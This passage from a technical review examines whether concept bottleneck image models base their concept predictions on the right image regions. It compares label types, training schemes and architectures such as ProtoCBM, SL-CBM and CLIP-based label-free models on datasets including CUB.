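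The same researchers found less clear results for chest X-rays from CheXpert, a collection of more than 220,000 images. The saliency maps for different findings looked different when each image had its own labels, but all highlighted similar areas with class-level labels. However, the share of each map's weight that fell inside regions outlined by radiologists never exceeded about 40 percent. Labels for each image gave better results for some findings, such as collapsed lung tissue, and class-level labels did for others, such as lung opacity. Many of the training labels were probably wrong, because an automatic system had extracted them from radiology reports and the researchers counted uncertain findings as present.

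### Changing only the labels

Saralajew and colleagues made the most direct comparison on CUB by training the same network once with class-level labels and once with per-image labels. They used the local-patch model from their blurring test, so they could trace each score to a single patch of the photograph without a saliency method. They counted a hit if the center of that patch lay within 34 pixels of the named part in a 224-by-224-pixel image. They tested only concepts that were present and correctly predicted, and whose part was visible.

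| Part named by the concept | Hit rate, class-level labels | Hit rate, per-image labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head and bill | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Body | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Wing | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Tail | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Leg | 0.03 | 0.04 |

With class-level labels, the network finds the head for head concepts but rarely finds the body for body concepts. The high score for head concepts doesn't show good grounding, because a network that used the head for every concept would also score well on head concepts and badly on all the others, which is roughly what happened here. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that the head had become a proxy for the rest of the bird. The head is highly distinctive of the species, and with class-level labels, recognizing the species is enough to predict the concepts.

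Masking supports this. Blurring the part that a concept names lowered the score by an average of 0.755 for concepts about the head, but by only 0.135 for concepts about other parts. It changed the predicted species in 49.4 percent of cases for the head and 13.9 percent for the other parts. Predictions of concepts about the body, wings and tail thus depend only weakly on those parts.

Concept predictors use the right evidence more often when trained on per-image labels than on class-level labels. The hit rate more than doubles for body concepts and nearly doubles for wing concepts. The network, images and list of concepts are the same in both cases, so the labels must be responsible. This is the strongest evidence that class-level labels cause part of the problem.

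Class-level labels do not cause all of the errors in locating concepts. Even with per-image labels, the hit rates for tails and legs are no better than randomly placed patches would achieve. That baseline is at most about 0.07, because a circle with a radius of 34 pixels covers about 7 percent of the image. Tails and legs are small and often hidden, and the network's coarse grid makes them harder to locate.

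A stricter test uses pairs of concepts that share a property but name different parts, such as "black wing" and "black tail". The network passes if its best patch for "black wing" is closer to the wing than to the tail, which would happen half the time with random patches. It passed 51.9 percent of the time with class-level labels and 56.9 percent with per-image labels. Per-image labels moved much of the evidence away from the head, but the best patch was still often closer to the wrong part.

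### What per-image labels cost

A network trained on per-image labels learns from one non-expert's judgments of each photograph. The table shows how this affected the models that Saralajew and colleagues trained, each measured against the kind of labels it learned from. AUC is the probability that an image with the concept scores higher than one without it, so 50 percent is chance.

| Model | Labels | Concept accuracy (%) | AUC (%) | Species accuracy (%) |
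|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | Class-level | 94.8 | 89.4 | 72.6 |
| CBM | Per-image | 80.2 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| CEM | Class-level | 94.9 | 90.2 | 76.9 |
| CEM | Per-image | 79.8 | 66.6 | 67.5 |
| Local-patch model | Class-level | 90.4 | 83.2 | 42.8 |
| Local-patch model | Per-image | 74.8 | 70.2 | 25.2 |

All three models get much worse on every measure. Some of the loss in concept accuracy is harmless, because the networks can no longer predict the labels by identifying the species. But the low AUC shows that they also have trouble telling images with a concept from images without it. This may help explain why CBMs with per-image labels were worse at detecting new attributes in SUB.

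Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, flipped concept labels in CUB at random to measure the effect of label noise. Flipping 20 percent of the labels reduced concept accuracy from 96.5 to 91.6 percent and species accuracy from 74.3 to 50.4 percent. Accuracy fell to an average of 66 percent for about a quarter of the concepts but stayed at 99 percent for the rest. Training the network to be less sensitive to small changes in its weights recovered only about 1 point of concept accuracy and 4 points of species accuracy.

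Real labeling errors may be harder to deal with than random ones. Occasional misclicks tend to cancel out over many photographs, but if many workers call a rufous belly "red", the network learns to do the same. Saralajew and colleagues weight each label by the worker's certainty, from 0.1 for parts the worker could not see to 1 for definite answers. This reduces the influence of doubtful labels but does not help when a worker is confident and wrong.

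Per-image labels do not entirely remove the incentive to infer concepts from the species. A network that recognized every species and output that species' class-level labels would match about 82 percent of the per-image labels, slightly more than the 80 percent that the CBM and CEM achieved after training on them. Saralajew and colleagues found that the CEM trained on class-level labels matched 81.2 percent of the per-image labels, compared with 79.8 percent for the CEM trained on per-image labels. A developer who chose between these two CEMs by their accuracy on per-image labels would therefore pick the one trained on class-level labels.

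## Do network design and joint training matter, and do local architectures help?

Per-image concept labels moved some of the evidence to the right part of the bird, but much of it stayed in the wrong place. Joint training and network design also affect what a concept predictor learns. Joint training optimizes the predictor partly to help predict the class, and ordinary image networks mix information from the whole photograph before they compute any concept score.

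### Joint training with a single concept

Margeloiu and colleagues tested joint training on the knee X-rays by training a separate CBM for each of the ten concepts. Each model predicted the severity of the arthritis from its score for that one concept. For comparison, they trained a "concept oracle", a label predictor that receives only the true value of the concept. If a score conveys little beyond its concept, it should predict severity about as well as the oracle does.

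The table gives the root mean square error on a scale of severity from 0 to 3.

| Model | One concept, lowest to highest error | One concept, average error | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint CBM | 0.44–0.50 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Sequential CBM | 0.56–0.76 | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Independent CBM | 0.58–0.79 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Concept oracle | 0.59–0.80 | 0.69 | 0.16 |

The joint model beat the oracle for each of the ten concepts, and it did nearly as well with one concept as with all ten. Its score for a single concept must therefore contain information about the grade that the concept itself does not provide.

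A simplified case shows why joint training produces such scores. Suppose the label predictor passes the score s on unchanged as its prediction of the grade, and both losses are squared errors. For an X-ray with concept value c and grade y, joint training then minimizes

(s − y)² + λ(s − c)²

and the best score is

s = (y + λc) / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, the value used for the knees, the best score is halfway between the concept and the grade. If a knee has grade 2 but no bone spur at the place the concept describes, the best score is 1, which wrongly suggests a spur. A larger λ brings the score closer to the concept value c, so the size of the effect depends on λ, as Margeloiu and colleagues acknowledge. Sequential and independent training fit the concept predictor to the concept labels alone, and those models' errors stay much closer to the oracle's.

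Joint training can help less when the bottleneck contains all ten concepts, and the joint and sequential models then have the same error. The oracle's error is 0.16, which shows that the ten true values nearly determine the grade. The CBMs' remaining error therefore comes mainly from mispredicted concepts rather than from concepts missing from the bottleneck.

The experiment shows leakage but not where in the X-ray the extra information comes from. It also uses knee X-rays, whereas on CUB the class-level concept labels already identify the species, so concept scores can carry species information even without a label loss.

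### How much do concepts reveal about the species?

Saralajew and colleagues estimated how often a CBM could identify a bird's species using only what its concepts express. They trained a linear classifier, a small neural network and a set of decision trees on crowdworkers' per-image labels for the usual 112 concepts, without the photographs. The neural network did best, identifying the species 37.5 percent of the time. Leaving out labels that the workers were unsure about did not help.

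The standard CBM and the CEM that Saralajew and colleagues trained on class-level labels identify 72.6 and 76.9 percent, about twice as many. This does not prove that the models use the wrong evidence, because the workers made mistakes, and a network that detected the same concepts more reliably would do better than their labels allow. A graded score can also express differences that a yes-or-no label cannot, such as the difference between pale and bright yellow. The researchers therefore treat 37 percent as a reference point, not an upper limit.

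To find the source of the extra accuracy, they used probes, simple linear classifiers trained on the outputs of a finished model. One probe predicts the species from the concept scores, and another from the scores rounded to 0 or 1. A CEM also has a vector for each concept, so a third probe uses those vectors. The table compares the probes' accuracy with the model's own, in percent.

| Model | Labels | Model's own species accuracy | Probe on scores | Probe on rounded scores | Probe on vectors |
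|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM | Class-level | 76.9 | 69.7 | 69.5 | 75.0 |
| CBM | Class-level | 72.6 | 69.0 | 68.5 | – |
| CEM | Per-image | 67.5 | 52.2 | 38.8 | 68.6 |
| CBM | Per-image | 58.2 | 57.2 | 52.1 | – |

The CEM is more accurate than its concept scores can explain, by 7.2 points with class-level labels and 15.3 points with per-image labels. The vectors contain most or all of the information that accounts for this difference.

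The smaller gap, the CEM's 7.2 points, is less certain than it looks. A standard CBM's label predictor receives only the concept scores, so it cannot bypass them. Yet with class-level labels, the probe is still 3.6 points less accurate than the CBM itself, perhaps because the probe is trained separately while the label predictor is trained jointly with the rest of the network. A similar shortfall could explain about half of the CEM's 7.2-point gap, but it could not explain the 15.3-point gap.

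Rounding the concept scores has almost no effect on the models trained on class-level labels, so most of their information about the species is in which concepts they predict as present rather than in the exact scores. We would expect this from a network that recognizes the species and outputs that species' list of concepts, but a network that detected every concept correctly would give the same result.

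The CBM trained on per-image labels is harder to defend. Its AUC for concepts was only 64 percent, yet its concept scores predict species with 57 percent accuracy, compared with only 37.5 percent for the true per-image labels. The workers' labeling errors would lower the AUC of even a perfect detector, so the comparison is not exact. Still, the scores are much more informative about the species than about what the workers saw.

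### Smaller patches and joint training

The probes measure how much information about the species the scores contain. Saralajew and colleagues then changed the network's design to see how the information gets there. All versions of their model compute a concept score in the same way:

1. An image network turns the photograph into a grid of feature vectors.
2. A small layer for each concept, called a head, converts the features in every grid cell into a vector for that concept.
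3. The model computes the cosine similarity between this vector and a learned vector for the concept.
4. The highest similarity in the grid becomes the concept score.

If z_j(p) is the vector for concept j in cell p, and v_j is the learned vector, the score is

s_j(x) = max_p cos(z_j(p), v_j)

The main change was to the image network. Each cell of ResNet50 can use most or all of the photograph, while BagNets, which are related networks, limit each cell to a small square patch. In a 224 by 224 pixel image, a 33 by 33 patch covers about 2 percent of the area, and a 9 by 9 patch covers less than 0.2 percent. The local-patch model from the blurring test is the version with BagNet-33, separate heads and no label loss.

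A linear probe measured the species information in the scores of each version. All versions learned from class-level labels, and the numbers are percentages.

| Image network | Heads | Training | Concept accuracy | AUC | Species accuracy of probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Separate | Concepts only | 95.8 | 92.9 | 72.1 |
| BagNet-33 | Separate | Concepts only | 90.4 | 83.2 | 42.8 |
| BagNet-17 | Separate | Concepts only | 84.0 | 80.0 | 32.0 |
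| BagNet-9 | Separate | Concepts only | 76.2 | 74.0 | 15.9 |
| BagNet-33 | Separate | Joint | 70.6 | 72.4 | 55.0 |
| ResNet50 | Shared | Concepts only | 82.5 | 84.0 | 64.7 |
| BagNet-33 | Shared | Concepts only | 77.2 | 70.5 | 20.6 |

The scores carry much less information about the species when the patches are small. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that most of the information in ResNet50's scores comes from visual context beyond a local patch.

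Part of the decline occurs because a network that predicts class-level labels less accurately also gives the probe less information. Small patches make concepts harder to predict even from the right evidence, because a patch of 9 by 9 pixels cannot show the shape of a bill or the pattern of a wing. The researchers also point out that the BagNets may differ from ResNet50 in more than patch size. The experiment shows that local features limit species information, but it does not show how much of the lost information came from the wrong evidence.

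The 43 percent that BagNet-33's scores support is close to the 37 percent reference. But similar amounts of information can come from different sources, and BagNet-33 used the bird's head as a proxy for other parts.

As the knee experiment would suggest, the label loss in joint training made BagNet-33's scores better at identifying species and worse at measuring concepts. Species accuracy from the scores rose from 43 to 55 percent, while concept accuracy fell from 90.4 to 70.6 percent, below the roughly 80 percent that always answering "absent" would achieve. Its AUC of 72.4 percent shows that it can still tell present concepts from absent ones to some extent, but clearly less well than before.

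However, this kind of problem can also occur without joint training. ResNet50 was trained without a label loss, yet its scores carried more information about the species than those of any other version.

Sharing one head among all concepts made the scores worse in both respects. A shared head gives each cell a single vector, which can be close to two concept vectors only if those are close to each other. A black wing with pale bars should match both "black wing" and "striped wing", but the cell's one vector may not be close to both. Separate heads avoid this problem by giving each cell a different vector for each concept.

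A standard CBM computes concept scores differently, which gives it another way to let one property of the image affect all concepts. Before the sigmoid, its score is a product of three factors:

w_j · z = ‖w_j‖ ‖z‖ cos θ_j

Here z is the feature vector for the whole image, w_j is the weight vector for concept j, and θ_j is the angle between them. The length ‖z‖ is the same for every concept, so a longer z makes all the scores more extreme. In the CBM that Saralajew and colleagues examined, the lengths of the two vectors explained 99.7 percent of the variance in scores, and the angle only 0.3 percent. When they fixed both lengths at 1, concept accuracy fell only from 82.8 to 81.6 percent, but species accuracy fell from 39.8 to 3.4 percent.

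They interpret this as evidence that the length carries information about the species, but it could also be a side effect of the restriction. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so its sigmoid lies between 0.27 and 0.73, and the label predictor may perform worse with such a narrow range of probabilities.

### Network depth and regularization

Raman and colleagues found that network depth had a decisive influence on locality leakage, the largest change in a concept score that a search can produce by altering pixels outside the concept's region. They trained networks with three to seven layers on their synthetic images of squares and triangles. Every network predicted all concepts perfectly, but leakage was at least 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it exceeded 0.9 for the networks with seven layers.

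Deeper networks usually have more parameters and features that each depend on a larger part of the image. Raman and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment twice, once with the number of parameters held constant and once with the area each feature covers held constant. The deepest networks still had a leakage of 1.0, and the researchers conclude that depth itself is mainly responsible for the leakage.

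This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding of Saralajew and colleagues that patch size matters most, because the two groups measured different things. On CUB, the rest of the bird is a useful cue, and small patches make it harder to combine that cue with the named part. The rest of a synthetic image offers no useful cue, so the CUB experiment is more relevant to ordinary photographs.

Small patches would not guarantee strict locality either. BagNet-33 takes its score from the best-matching patch, which can be anywhere in the photograph, so painting a convincing black wing onto the background could raise the score for "black wing".

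Raman and colleagues also tried three common changes to training, none of which solved the problem:

- Early stopping ends training before a network fits its training data too closely. Leakage was lower after fewer rounds of training, but so was accuracy. Networks trained for 30 rounds or more predicted every concept correctly and had a leakage of at least 0.9.
- Weight decay penalizes large weights. Strong weight decay reduced the leakage of a seven-layer network to about 0.5, at the cost of accuracy.
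- Adversarial training adds images altered to mislead the network. Leakage stayed between 0.6 and 0.9, and for networks with six or seven layers it was at least 0.8.

The failure of adversarial training is surprising, since leakage measures how easily altered images mislead a network. This may be because adversarial training usually involves small alterations, whereas locality leakage allows any change outside the region.

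### Why a feature's position does not show its source

Several newer CBMs try to keep evidence local by predicting concepts from individual grid cells. This works only if a cell over the wing contains information about the wing and not the rest of the bird, which ordinary networks do not ensure.

In a convolutional network, each layer combines neighboring cells of the layer before it. A cell therefore depends on a patch of the photograph that grows with every layer. If layer l combines k_l by k_l cells, and the layers before it have strides t_1, …, t_{l−1} (the number of cells they move between one output and the next), the width of the patch is

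r_l = r_{l−1} + (k_l − 1) · t_1 · … · t_{l−1}, with r_0 = 1

When each layer combines 3 by 3 cells with a stride of 2, the width of the image region that one cell can depend on grows from 3 pixels to 7, 15, 31, 63, 127 and 255. After seven layers, a single cell can depend on the whole width of a 224-pixel image.

Vision transformers mix information even sooner. In each layer, the new features of a patch include a weighted sum over all patches:

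Σ_q α_pq U z(q)

where z(q) is the feature vector of patch q, U is a learned matrix, and α_pq is the weight that patch p gives to patch q. A patch over the wing can therefore take in information about the breast in the very first layer.

A cell over a goldfinch's wing might contain some numbers that encode the wing and others that encode the yellow breast nearby. A concept predictor that uses only this cell can still predict "black wing" from the numbers that encode the breast.

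### ProtoCBM

Standard CBMs average the features of all grid cells into one vector and predict every concept from it. Huang and colleagues suspected that this averaging leads concept predictors to use unrelated regions. Their alternative, ProtoCBM, keeps the cells separate:

1. An image network turns the photograph into a grid of feature vectors.
2. The model compares every cell with 2,000 learned vectors called prototypes, which are meant to represent parts of birds.
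3. The activation of each prototype is its similarity to the best-matching cell.
4. A linear layer computes the concept scores from these activations, and the label predictor then computes the species from the scores.

If z(p) is the feature vector in cell p, and v_i is prototype i, its activation is

a_i(x) = max_p sim(z(p), v_i)

Huang and colleagues make a map for a concept by taking the ten prototypes with the largest weights for that concept and averaging their similarities to each cell.

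They acknowledge that a cell in the last layer need not describe the same place in the photograph, so they add two losses meant to align the two. Cross-layer alignment uses an early layer, where features are still close to the pixels. For every pair of cells, it pushes their similarity in the last layer toward their similarity in the early layer. Cross-image alignment flips or rotates the photograph and requires the features to move with it. If f(x) is the grid of features and T is the flip or rotation, the loss is

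‖f(T(x)) − T(f(x))‖²

A third loss, prediction alignment, uses a list of which concepts describe the same part. It pulls the centers of those concepts' maps together and pushes apart the maps of concepts about different parts. None of the three losses uses the marked positions of parts.

The table shows the average concept trustworthiness score (CTS) on CUB, with the losses added one after another.

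| Model | Five convolutional networks | Three vision transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | 22.7 | 12.6 |
| ProtoCBM without extra losses | 45.2 | 33.1 |
| + cross-layer alignment | 50.4 | 36.4 |
| + prediction alignment | 63.0 | 42.2 |
| + cross-image alignment | 67.3 | 45.3 |

These gains are large, and species accuracy also rose by about 2 points on average. The prototypes made the biggest difference.

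However, the losses do not guarantee that the evidence is local. If every cell stored the label "goldfinch" along with its own content, flipping the photograph would flip the cells too, and cross-image alignment would not penalize the extra label. Prediction alignment has a similar gap, because the maps for all forehead concepts could agree on the tail. This loss also acts directly on the map positions that CTS evaluates.

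The comparison with standard CBMs also changes both the model and the method for making the maps, since ProtoCBM's maps come from its own prototypes and the standard CBM's come from Grad-CAM++. The linear layer can use all 2,000 prototypes for a concept, but the map shows only ten, so it leaves out part of the evidence if the others matter. The masking test by Huang and colleagues avoids these problems, and its results suggest that the extra losses changed what the model depends on, at least to some degree.

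### SL-CBM

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *SL-CBM*, use a different design that produces a map for every concept as part of the prediction. Their main version builds on CLIP, which provides a feature vector for each patch of the image and a summary vector for the whole image. It works as follows:

1. A layer computes a weighted sum of the features in each patch, with separate weights for each concept. The results form one map per concept.
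2. The model separately compares the summary vector with CLIP's representation of each concept's name.
3. An attention layer combines the maps and these similarities into the concept scores.
4. A linear label predictor computes the class from the scores.

Besides the usual concept and class losses, training includes a penalty that favors sharper maps, in which fewer concepts stand out at each position.

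Zhang and colleagues tested the maps on RIVAL-10, a dataset of about 26,000 images in ten classes, with outlines for 18 attributes such as "horn" and "tail". Let B be the highlighted area and M the outlined attribute. They used two measures of overlap:

IoU = |B ∩ M| / |B ∪ M|

C-IoU = |B ∩ M| / |B|

The second measure is the share of the highlighted area that lies on the attribute, so a small map can score well even if it misses most of the attribute. Both scores are weighted by the model's class accuracy.

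| Model | Concept accuracy (%) | IoU (%) | C-IoU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc CBM on a vision transformer | 40.0 | 4.7 | 13.9 |
| CSS, an earlier CBM based on CLIP | 85.7 | 17.1 | 39.3 |
| SL-CBM | 90.2 | 16.2 | 44.6 |

SL-CBM has the highest concept accuracy and C-IoU, but its IoU is slightly lower than that of CSS, whose maps come from Grad-CAM. The improvement therefore depends on the measure. More than half of the highlighted area still lies outside the attribute.

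On CUB, Zhang and colleagues masked photographs with the maps and recorded how the probability of the species changed, but did not compare the maps with the positions of parts. SL-CBM did best on two of the three measures, though these test the evidence for the species, not for a named part. Replacing predicted concepts with true ones made SL-CBM's species predictions more accurate and those of the other two models less accurate. This is a practical advantage, but it could reflect SL-CBM's higher concept accuracy (83.7 percent, compared with 69.4 and 59.2 percent).

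A more basic limitation of the design is that the concept scores depend on both the maps and the summary vector, which describes the whole image. A score can therefore rest partly on other evidence even when its map is correct.

### Prototype-grounded concept models

The strictest way to keep a concept predictor from using the rest of the image is to remove the rest of the image first. Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, do this with a segmenter, a network that divides an image into parts. Their model predicts concepts in four steps:

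1. The segmenter cuts out each part and masks everything else.
2. An image network turns the part into a vector and compares it with a set of learned prototypes. This gives a probability for each prototype.
3. Each prototype has its own list of concept probabilities, and the part inherits a weighted average of these lists.
4. The model rounds the concept values to 0 or 1 and passes them to the label predictor.

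If q_ij is the probability that part i matches prototype j, and π_jk is the probability of concept k for that prototype, then

P(concept k in part i) = Σ_j q_ij π_jk

Suppose someone's hair matches a prototype of blond hair with probability 0.8 and one of brown hair with probability 0.2. If the concept "blond hair" has a probability of 0.95 for the first prototype and 0.05 for the second, its probability for this person is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77.

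Users can also look at the prototypes. Halfway through training, the model replaces each prototype with the most similar part of a real image and computes the prototype's vector from that part. The vector therefore can't contain anything the part doesn't show. If a prototype labeled "blond hair" shows a hat, a user can delete it or correct its list of concepts.

Colamonaco and colleagues tested such corrections on pairs of colored handwritten digits, after training the model on partly wrong concept labels. Deleting the wrong prototypes raised concept accuracy from 92.9 to 96.9 percent, and correcting them raised it from 92.8 to 97.8 percent. In ordinary training, the model was about as accurate as a standard CBM on digits and birds. It was somewhat worse on photographs of faces, where its concept accuracy was 78.5 percent and the standard CBM's was 81.3 percent.

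Masking guarantees that hidden pixels do not enter the concept prediction for a part, but it does not restrict which evidence the model uses within that part. In a scene of simple objects, where each part is a whole object, the model could still use an object's color to predict its shape. The segmenter also processes the entire image before choosing what to cut out, so the mask's outline could contain clues from elsewhere in the image.

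For CUB, Colamonaco and colleagues used no segmenter and treated the whole photograph as one part. This masks nothing, so the guarantee has no effect on CUB, the dataset where most of the evidence about misplaced concepts comes from. They also did not measure whether the evidence for a concept lies on the named part.

### Conflicting results for ProtoCBM

Yan and colleagues compared all three designs with ordinary CBMs and got very different results for ProtoCBM. Their main experiment uses ViT-L/14, a vision transformer trained as part of CLIP. The table shows CTS on CUB with this network and with CLIP's ResNet-50.

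| Model | CTS with ViT-L/14 | CTS with ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential CBM | 56.2 | 38.2 |
| CEM | 47.2 | 42.0 |
| ProtoCBM | 27.6 | 40.7 |
| SL-CBM | 24.3 | 29.2 |
| Prototype-grounded model | 51.7 | 53.5 |

With the transformer, ProtoCBM scores half as high as the sequential CBM, but in the original study it scored about three times as high as a standard CBM, including on transformers.

The choice of image network explains some of this. With ResNet-50, ProtoCBM is slightly ahead of the sequential CBM. Huang and colleagues also found lower scores on transformers. But 40.7 is still far below the 63 to 71 they reported for ProtoCBM on convolutional networks.

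How the maps were made probably matters too. Huang and colleagues used the ten most important prototypes, whereas Yan and colleagues used Grad-CAM for every model. ProtoCBM takes each prototype's activation from one best-matching cell. Grad-CAM identifies the feature channels that mattered in those cells and then highlights every cell where the same channels are strong, so its peak may lie in a cell that the model did not use. With the transformer, ProtoCBM's maps also came from a different layer, the output of the last block, while those for the sequential CBM and the CEM came from that block's input. With ResNet-50, all maps came from the same layer, which makes that comparison fairer.

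The definition of the score is a less likely cause, because the two versions are nearly equivalent on CUB. However, Huang and colleagues cropped each photograph to the bird, and Yan and colleagues do not mention doing so for CUB. With a window 90 pixels wide, a peak at the center of a bird 90 pixels long counts as a hit for almost any part, but on a bird 200 pixels long the same peak misses the head and tail. Smaller birds could help explain the sequential CBM's high score, but they should have raised ProtoCBM's score as well.

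The average also weights rare and common concepts equally. When Yan and colleagues instead weighted every image-concept pair equally, ProtoCBM's score with the transformer rose from 27.6 to 35.9, while the sequential CBM's hardly changed. No experiment varies these factors one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

Yan and colleagues' removal test with matched controls does not depend on maps. The table shows how often hiding the named part lowered the concept score more than hiding a similar area of the same object did. If the named part mattered no more than the rest of the object, this would happen about half the time. MonuMAI contains photographs of buildings, and CelebA contains photographs of faces.

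| Dataset | CEM (%) | ProtoCBM (%) | Prototype-grounded model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 67.7 | 60.2 | 83.7 |
| FunnyBirds | 82.8 | 92.6 | 88.2 |
| CelebA | 53.8 | 70.5 | 92.1 |
| MonuMAI | 69.3 | 82.1 | 85.1 |
| Pascal-Part | 62.0 | 69.4 | 72.8 |
| PACO-LVIS | 51.3 | 52.8 | 64.6 |

ProtoCBM depends on the named part more often than the CEM does on five of the six datasets, though only barely on PACO-LVIS. Yet the CEM often scores higher on the Grad-CAM maps, as on CelebA, where its CTS is 86.8 and ProtoCBM's is 62.9. Grad-CAM therefore seems to underestimate how much ProtoCBM uses the right region.

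The prototype-grounded model does best on every dataset except FunnyBirds. But in this comparison its segmenter learned from marked regions, which the other two models did not have, so its lead may come from this extra information rather than its design.

On CUB, ProtoCBM does worse than the CEM in the removal test and in the CTS comparisons with both image networks. Its prototypes appear to help on some kinds of images, but the large advantage that Huang and colleagues found on birds does not carry over to these networks.

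## Do concepts supplied by vision-language models rest on better evidence?

The concept predictors compared so far learned from human labels, and much of the wrong evidence they rely on comes from training on CUB's class-level labels. Label-free CBMs don't use those labels, but they have a similar problem because their supervision comes from models that usually score a photograph as a whole.

### From a phrase to a concept score

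A label-free CBM starts with a list of phrases from a language model. Jeon and colleagues, for example, asked GPT-4o which colors, patterns and shapes a bird's beak, wing or tail can have, and then which of these descriptions fit each species. The language model works from the species' names, without the photographs.

CLIP then connects the phrases to the photographs. Its image encoder turns a photograph x into a vector, and its text encoder turns a phrase t_k into a vector of the same length. The score is the cosine similarity of the two:

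S_k(x) = cos(e_image(x), e_text(t_k))

Some models, such as LaBo, pass these scores directly to the label predictor. LF-CBM, by Oikarinen and colleagues, instead uses them as targets to train a linear layer on top of a frozen image network. The layer learns to produce scores that rise and fall across the photographs as CLIP's do. For each concept, training standardizes both sets of scores, cubes every value and increases the cosine similarity between the results. Cubing gives most of the weight to photographs with extreme scores, since a value of 2 becomes 8 while 0.5 becomes 0.125.

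These formulas do not refer to any location in the image. The vector e_image(x) describes the whole photograph, and the score for "black wing" rises whenever that vector moves closer to the phrase, whether because of the wing, the yellow breast or the background. LF-CBM then trains its own concept predictor to reproduce this score, including any part that comes from outside the wing.

Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested whether CLIP's score depends on the named part being visible. For a class that normally has a certain part, they compared the scores of photographs that show the part with the scores of photographs that don't. They also scored photographs of another class that never has the part. The failure rate is how often, within the same class, a group of photographs not showing the part had a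 higher average score than a group showing it. A score unrelated to the part would fail half the time.

| Dataset | Same class, part visible | Same class, part not visible | Other class | Failure rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonuMAI (buildings) | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 40 |
| CUB | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 50 |
| ImageNet (everyday objects) | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 40 |

CLIP's scores clearly separate the classes but are nearly the same whether or not the part is visible. The test may somewhat understate CLIP's sensitivity to visibility, because photographs that leave out a part are more often close-ups, and Kazmierczak and colleagues suspect that close-ups raise the score. Even so, a CBM that learns from these scores gets almost no information about whether the part is in view.

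CHILI, a proposed remedy, divides CLIP's score into contributions from individual image patches and attention heads, the units that move information between patches. It gives more weight to heads whose maps overlap with outlines of the named parts. The AUC for detecting whether a photograph shows the part rose from 0.485 to 0.533 on CUB and from 0.495 to 0.596 on ImageNet. Both results are still close to the chance level of 0.5.

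### Pointing and deleting

Jeon and colleagues tested whether CBMs trained with vision-language models locate their concepts correctly. They used CUB, 398 animal categories from ImageNet, photographs of 196 car models (Stanford Cars) and photographs of skin diseases (Fitzpatrick17k). They marked where the parts or lesions are in 100 of the skin disease images and in 300 images from each of the other datasets.

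They kept the area where a concept's Grad-CAM map reaches at least half its maximum and checked whether this area contained the marked point. They measured the overlap (IoU) between this area and a marked box around the part. They then set all pixels in the box to zero and recorded how far the concept score fell, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The table also shows how often the concepts that contributed most to the predicted class were present, according to GPT-4o. VLG-CBM and LCBM are two other label-free designs, explained below.

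| Dataset | Model | Concepts present (%) | Point in area (%) | Overlap with box (%) | Drop after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | LF-CBM | 44.7 | 65.3 | 28.3 | 0.110 |
| CUB | VLG-CBM | 68.2 | 53.8 | 22.7 | 0.086 |
| CUB | LCBM | 76.6 | 72.4 | 29.7 | 0.177 |
| Animals | LF-CBM | 57.8 | 56.9 | 26.3 | 0.059 |
| Animals | VLG-CBM | 75.7 | 54.8 | 23.8 | 0.013 |
| Animals | LCBM | 76.1 | 82.4 | 28.6 | 0.098 |
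| Cars | LF-CBM | 59.3 | 38.3 | 18.2 | 0.037 |
| Cars | VLG-CBM | 68.9 | 20.9 | 11.7 | 0.073 |
| Cars | LCBM | 65.5 | 71.6 | 30.4 | 0.156 |
| Skin | LF-CBM | 46.8 | 86.6 | 35.3 | 0.164 |
| Skin | VLG-CBM | 50.5 | 64.8 | 22.1 | 0.104 |
| Skin | LCBM | 53.3 | 84.6 | 36.9 | 0.273 |

On CUB, LF-CBM keeps 87 percent of its concept score after the deletion and VLG-CBM keeps 90 percent. On the animals, LF-CBM keeps 94 percent and VLG-CBM keeps 99 percent. These results agree with the masking test by Raman and colleagues, in which hiding the named part affected a label-free CBM no more than hiding a different part.

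Jeon and colleagues did not delete control regions, so some of each drop may come from the black box itself rather than from losing the object part it covers. Even the small drops of LF-CBM and VLG-CBM may therefore overstate the effect of losing the part.

The figures for concepts present are probably too high, because the researchers prompted GPT-4o to avoid being strict, accept partial matches and answer "present" when in doubt. When they used CUB's human annotations instead, the share of concepts present fell to 24 percent for LF-CBM, 55 percent for VLG-CBM and 63 percent for LCBM. Even with the lenient prompt, GPT-4o marked only 46 percent of the phrases with the highest raw CLIP scores as present in the CUB photographs.

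### Why a detector does not ground the scores

VLG-CBM replaces CLIP's whole-image score with the output of an object detector, Grounding DINO. The detector takes a photograph and a list of phrases, and returns boxes that each have a matching phrase and a confidence value. The training label for a concept is 1 if the detector finds at least one box for it with a confidence above a threshold τ:

c̃_k(x) = 1 if some box for phrase k has confidence above τ, and 0 otherwise

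This gives each photograph its own labels, from a model that has to locate each concept in the image. Accordingly, VLG-CBM's most influential concepts are present in the photograph more often than LF-CBM's on all four datasets. But its maps contain the marked point less often than LF-CBM's on all four, and only 21 percent of the time on the car dataset.

The two findings are compatible because the training labels omit the detector's boxes. VLG-CBM's concept predictor is a linear layer on a frozen image network, and its loss depends only on whether its score matches a label of 0 or 1. If the detector finds a round headlight on every Jeep of a certain model, the predictor can learn to recognize the Jeep and correctly predict a round headlight without using the headlight as evidence. VLG-CBM also uses the boxes to crop some training images, but this does not tie a score to a region either. Jeon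 and colleagues point out that the "grounding" in this method applies to labeling concepts, not to predicting them.

This explains why good labels do not guarantee good localization, but not why VLG-CBM does worse than LF-CBM. The two models use the same image network, but the tests seem to cover different concepts for each, since the researchers made maps for influential concepts that GPT-4o had confirmed. LF-CBM's concepts may simply describe larger parts.

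### LCBM

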